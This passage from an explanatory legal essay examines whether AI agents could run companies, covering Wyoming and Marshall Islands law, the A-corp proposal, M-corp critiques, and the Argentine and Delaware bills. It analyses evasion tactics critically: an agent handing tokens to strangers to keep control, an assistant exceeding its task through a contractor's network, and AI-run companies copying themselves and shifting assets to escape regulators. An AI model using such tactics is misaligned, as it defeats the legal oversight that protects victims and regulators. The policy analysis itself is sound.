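A founder following Bayern's advice would have changed these defaults. If the operating agreement lets the company continue without members, and the courts accept that, the agent keeps trading after April. Very few people could then object. Only a member can ask a Wyoming court to dissolve an LLC because its business is unlawful. A former member can sue over illegal, fraudulent or oppressive conduct, but only by "the managers or those members in control", and it is doubtful whether an AI agent is either. The state can cancel the company's registration if it loses its registered agent, fails to pay its annual fee or ignores a valid subpoena, but an AI agent with $1 million can avoid all three.

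Under the 2021 DAO text, the result would have been nearly the same. That text had no rule for a company that lost its last member, so the 90-day rule in the ordinary act would presumably have applied. The main difference is that an algorithmically managed DAO LLC would still have had a manager after Dana left, because the statute vested management in the smart contract. The secretary of state could also dissolve the company if it no longer had a lawful purpose.

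Since 2022, a Wyoming DAO LLC has had no 90-day grace period. It dissolves on 1 January, when its last member withdraws. The loss of human control is a second ground for dissolution. Any interested party, including Dana if she still has a claim to the money, can ask a court to order the dissolution. An agreement that waives the 90 days would probably not help, since the DAO chapter has its own rule, with no waiting period.

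An agent might be able to avoid the first ground, because token holders become members by default. If it expected Dana to leave, it could send tokens to a few strangers in advance, and on a literal reading the company would never be without members. It is harder to say whether the company would still be under human control, because the strangers might have enough votes to replace the agent without knowing that the company exists.

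In the Marshall Islands, Dana's resignation also dissolves the company without a grace period, and the Registrar can order dissolution because no human is in control. Other people can go to court only if further efforts are futile. This is the only one of the four laws under which an official is likely to find out without a complaint, because it requires an annual ownership report.

The agent still has the key in every case. Dissolution changes who is legally entitled to the $1 million, but the blockchain will still execute the agent's next payment. Whoever winds up the company needs the key or the power to change the smart contract. Otherwise they must turn to someone a court can reach, such as the business that hosts the agent or an exchange that handles the money. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) suggests that AI software with no traceable owner should go to the first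 party to gain access to it and take custody. That would not entitle a stranger to take the money of Dana's old company, because a dissolved company still owns its property until someone winds it up.

### A paid member who decides nothing

Suppose that before Dana resigns, the company admits a man who receives $500 a year to remain a member and decide nothing. An ordinary Wyoming LLC would survive the resignation because it would still have a member, and its operating agreement could leave every decision to the agent.

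Bayern nevertheless considers an arrangement with a single remaining member fragile. By default, a sole member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and keep the company's gains. A man paid $500 a year would obviously be tempted if he could legally take $1 million. The founder could reduce that temptation by requiring an outsider's consent to any amendment, which the uniform act allows.

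Bayern also describes a more elaborate version with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs 990 votes, and 20 members have been paid to vote against everything, so the members can never change anything. A court can sometimes dissolve a deadlocked company, but judges rarely do so, and this one would be working as designed.

The 2021 text of Wyoming's DAO law would have suited these arrangements well, because it let the smart contract manage the company and did not require human control.

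The current Wyoming text is much less accommodating. The articles must explain how the members manage the company, and a human must be in control. If the paid man can still rewrite the agreement and dismiss the agent, he probably has control in the usual company-law sense, even if he never uses it. The company then complies, but the agent stays in charge only as long as he allows it. If the founder has blocked him with Bayern's precautions, such as vetoes and private contracts, the agent is safe from him, but the company probably has no human in control, and those precautions would be the best evidence of that. Cross-ownership fails for a similar reason. Two DAO LLCs that own each other both have a member, but neither has a human in control once the founder has left.

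In the Marshall Islands, the company could truthfully report the paid man as its beneficial owner, since he holds the whole membership. If it instead had 1,000 members with equal shares, none would come near the 25% threshold, and the company would have to identify whoever actually controls it. That would be an AI agent, which has no passport number to report.

### Manfred and Aineko LLC

There is no well-known case of an AI agent running a DAO LLC. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because neither register records whether a person or a program holds a company's keys. The closest documented attempt used an ordinary LLC in Ohio.

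In May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company called Aineko LLC. According to JBizNews, ClawBank claims that Manfred did so without direct instruction and was the first AI agent to do this. TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*, a summary of a CoinDesk report, says Manfred also obtained a federal tax number, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Manfred's developer, Justice Conder, designed it to trade cryptocurrencies.

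The announcement shows that an AI agent can handle much of the paperwork involved in starting a company, but not that the company can do without people. According to the blog Rentier Digital, Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would be legally responsible if it broke a contract or caused harm, whereas in Bayern's method the founder leaves the company.

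## Whether law should allow companies run by AI

Manfred's company had a human who was responsible for it. Lawyers, founders and legislators disagree about whether every company run by AI should have one, and in 2026 the dispute reached lawmakers in Argentina and Delaware.

### The case for AI-run companies

The idea of an organization run by software predates the AI agents that could run one. In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described DAOs as organizations with automation at the center and humans at the edges. Software would hold the money and apply the rules, and people would do the jobs that software could not. Such an organization can hold cryptocurrency without registering anywhere, but it can't easily rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier that took its money and didn't deliver. Manfred's LLC, tax number and bank account were meant to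 solve these problems.

Some founders now argue that the public needs such companies as much as the agents do. In *Principals*, D'Souza (2026) distinguishes an agent, which acts for someone else, from a principal, who is accountable if something goes wrong. D'Souza, whose startup Boardy offers an AI agent, complains that AI has produced billions of agents and no new principals. D'Souza argues that the economy needs AI that can take responsibility for itself, because people don't trust an agent with nothing to lose.

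The essay's main example is a dispute with Air Canada. In November 2022 the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking at full price. Air Canada refused to pay and told a tribunal that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay.

This example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. The customer got his money because the law did not treat the chatbot as separate from the airline. If Air Canada had put the chatbot in its own company with $100 in the bank, the customer would have had an AI principal to sue, but might have recovered only $100. A separate company makes an AI agent more accountable only if the company has enough money to pay for the harm it does, or if someone else has to pay when it can't.

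### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues begin with a different problem, which is that a victim may not be able to tell which AI caused the harm. In their example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents made by other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's access point. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to approving the use of that access point.

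They call the first part of the problem "thin identity", meaning a link from each AI action to a human who might be liable. The second part, "thick identity", means telling the agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because the owner in the example could not realistically have prevented the harm. Punishing that owner would deter nobody, but taking an agent's money might deter the agent, whether or not it is conscious.

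The proposed "A-corp" would have to disclose its human owners when it is formed, and a sale of the company would take effect only once publicly recorded. The AI manager that holds the company's master key could give other agents narrower permissions. One agent might be allowed to read the network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check an agent's permission before dealing with it. The company could not escape liability by arguing that an agent had exceeded its authority, since the law would recognize only the company.

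The argument about thick identity is more speculative. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and in an A-corp these would belong to the company, so a court could seize them. The manager would therefore have a reason to supervise other agents closely and to share control only with those that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their assets and close. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with stable goals, and that the law could influence their behavior with ordinary penalties.

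Nobody has tested this prediction, and it supports less than it might seem to. Competition would favor companies that are good at keeping their assets, whether they do so by obeying the law or by breaking it without getting caught.

An A-corp differs from a DAO LLC mainly in its treatment of owners. Wyoming does not require owners to be identified, and the Marshall Islands requires it mainly for larger ones. An A-corp's owner could also leave all management to the AI, while Wyoming requires members to have at least a share in management. Such an owner would probably satisfy Wyoming's human-control clause only by keeping the power to take the key back.

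The owners would also have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested, though courts could still hold them personally liable in the exceptional cases that existing law allows. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as an incentive to use the new form, and say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. They also suggest that the law may eventually have to require an A-corp for every capable AI agent. Such a requirement matters because people planning to misuse an agent would be the least likely to register it voluntarily.

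### The case against

In *The Rights Monster*, released on 2 December 2026, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Erik Hoel is a researcher at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Much of the paper is about whether AI systems are conscious, but it also criticises what they call machine corporations, or M-corps.

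Their first objection is that nobody in an M-corp can go to prison. Markovic (2026) summarizes the argument in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*: the worst that can happen to such a company is a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose a company can make $5 million by breaking a rule, with a 20% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, which makes the expected fine $2 million. A human manager might still refuse because of the one-in-five chance of prison. To deter a company with no such manager, the fine would have to be more than $25 million, and the company would need to have that much left when the court came to collect.

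This difference is largest for offenses for which executives actually go to prison, such as serious fraud. Many other corporate offenses end in a fine even when humans run the company, and for those an M-corp would be in much the same position as its competitors.

Proving a crime could also be harder. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended, and the closest equivalent in an M-corp would be the AI's reasoning logs, which could contain millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read. But human executives seldom write down their reasoning, so readable logs could be better evidence than prosecutors have now. For this reason, Hoel and Aguirre want AI decisions to be readable in court.

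Hoel adds a political objection in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026). Companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI that runs a company can use them all. The AI would not own these rights, but that makes little practical difference if nobody can overrule its decisions.

### Copying and the power to dissolve

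The most serious objection is that companies run by AI could copy themselves to evade regulators. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files lawsuits, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold those assets. In 2018, LoPucki had described software copying itself into new companies, but in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario the copies also cooperate to protect their money.

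The Marshall Islands is an odd setting for this story because its law has a human-control clause and requires annual ownership reports. Its register is also small enough that thousands of new companies would be easy to notice. However, one willing person with a passport might be able to sign for the whole group. The scheme would work better in a US state that does not require LLCs to report their owners.

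Alexander and Simon (2026) are much less worried about AI-run companies. Their paper, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, is mainly about whether an AI with the rights of a human being could lawfully be switched off. They set companies aside early on because a state can dissolve any company it has created, and so already has an off-switch.

This convincingly answers whether AI-run companies would have a right to survive, but it is less helpful on whether a state could stop them in practice. Only the state that created a company can dissolve it, so a New York court can seize property in New York but can't dissolve a company formed in the Marshall Islands. Even in the state that created the company, officials usually need a legal ground and sometimes a court order. Dissolution also leaves the software running, perhaps with the keys to the money, as in Dana's case. And a regulator who closes companies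 one at a time can't keep up if closing one takes six months and forming one takes an hour.

So the copying scenario favors Hoel and Aguirre over anyone who would rely on dissolution alone. It is also a problem for the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents to twins who are each happy as long as one of them succeeds. If one twin is punished, she can hand her property to the other, so the law has to treat the pair as one. They say their proposal can handle copies that care about each other "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp", but in the copying scenario the copies are deliberately spread over thousands of companies.

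Public ownership records would help, because a court could look for other companies with the same owner and freeze their assets before the money moved. Courts can already reverse some transfers that a debtor makes to cheat creditors. But both remedies depend on the records naming the real owner, and a group that hides its assets has a strong reason to hide its owner too.

Hoel and Aguirre want each jurisdiction to require any company formed or doing business there to have one or more named people who actually control it and answer for its conduct. According to Markovic, they also want a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, more liability for developers of opaque agents, and international anti-money-laundering standards that could cut M-corps off from banks. These standards may be the most effective measure against foreign companies, because banks can refuse to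 serve companies that local courts have no power to dissolve.

Their main rule goes further than the A-corp, whose owner need not control anything. But they admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another. The first problem also arises with the man paid $500 a year to be a member. Requiring every company to have a human also does little to prevent copying if one human can serve a thousand companies. Legislators could limit how many companies one person can serve, or make that person liable for all of them, which would at least lead people to charge more for signing.

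### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 the Argentine government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run by AI agents, as part of a plan to replace the company law in force since 1972. The bill also covered DAOs, according to Muñoz (2026) in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. President Javier Milei promoted the idea in the Financial Times. Landymore (2026), in *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*, describes Milei's "non-human corporations" as companies run completely by AI agents.

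The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the idea within days, warning that a country that made AIs legal persons could become "an AI state", with its people in effect ruled by non-human corporations. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) accepts the warning but replies that companies already behave like non-human intelligences, pursuing profit whatever the damage to human life, and cites the Dutch East India Company and fossil fuel companies. The comparison is partly right, but those companies needed people at every level. Employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and police can arrest a director, whereas a company with no humans in it would lack these checks.

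In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues argued that Milei had the right instinct and that Harari's objection had force only because the bill was incomplete. Article 14 required an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name, which they called "a label, not a leash". The bill also made the company pay for harm done by its AI agents. But it had no registry of agents, no digital keys and no disclosure of owners, so a victim might never find out which company to sue.

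The bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), so it was not quite as free of humans as Milei's phrase suggested. On paper this is much stricter than the A-corp, since the promoter could lose everything and therefore has a strong reason to watch what the AI does. But a founder could look for a promoter with no assets. Unlimited liability would mean little to that person, and a victim would be no better off than with an empty company.

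In June the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before a Senate committee, where critics raised liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the governing party revived the committee debate in August despite the criticism, and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) says the government then decided to amend the bill, mainly the part on automated companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported on 19 August that the change would require these companies to have a responsible person. The bill was still before the Senate at that time.

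The effect of adding a responsible person depends on the bill's wording. The bill already named two humans, a promoter and a legal representative, but a promoter usually just sets up the company, and a legal representative usually signs and receives documents for it. A responsible person might have to answer for what the company does while it is trading, which would bring Argentina close to the rule that Hoel and Aguirre want. If the person only has to lend a name, the bill would require a third human signature but change little else.

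### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal is more cautious about how AI-run companies would start, but it apparently requires less of the humans in them. The draft would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which Hoel and Aguirre describe as similar to a single-member LLC but run entirely by an AI agent. The draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee by early December 2026, according to Markovic, but it was not law. Hoel fears that the proposal could give AI rights a "jump start" in 2027.

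Under the single-member rule, an Artificial Intelligence Company has an owner, unlike Bayern's memberless LLC. But unless Delaware requires a human somewhere in the chain of ownership, that owner could be another Artificial Intelligence Company, so the rule would not guarantee that any person was involved.

The draft's best answer to the copying scenario is a supervised trial. Officials can limit the number of companies they admit, watch for connections between them, and stop admitting new ones if something goes wrong. A group of M-corps that needs a thousand new companies in a week would try to form them elsewhere. Argentina's bill relies instead on a person who has something to lose, and that protection would still work after a trial had ended.

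The draft also exempts records from disclosure, and it has drawn questions from Congress. Some secrecy is reasonable, since companies won't join a trial that exposes their trade secrets. But the trial is mainly meant to show how often AI managers break rules or lose other people's money, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the records. Delaware also earns a great deal from registering companies, so there is a case for letting someone other than the state check the results.

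### What state bans on AI personhood cover

At least four US states, including Idaho and Utah, prohibit legal personhood for AI. The bans respond to some groups' longstanding demands for such personhood. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) names the Sentience Institute, the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights as such groups. In a state with a ban, an AI system should not be able to persuade a court that it owns a house or can sue in its own name.

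But as Markovic points out, an M-corp would be an ordinary company with software in charge, so, like Bayern's LLC, it probably falls outside these bans. A state that wants to prevent AI-run companies has to regulate who controls a company, as Wyoming did for DAO LLCs with its human-control clause. It also has to decide how to treat companies formed in other states.

California has approached the problem through liability. Its AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. This applies whether or not the AI runs a company. If a founder sets up an LLC, hands it to an agent and leaves, a victim could still sue the business that developed the agent, and that business could not defend itself by blaming the agent. The victim would first have to find out whose agent it was, and would still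 have to prove the rest of the case.
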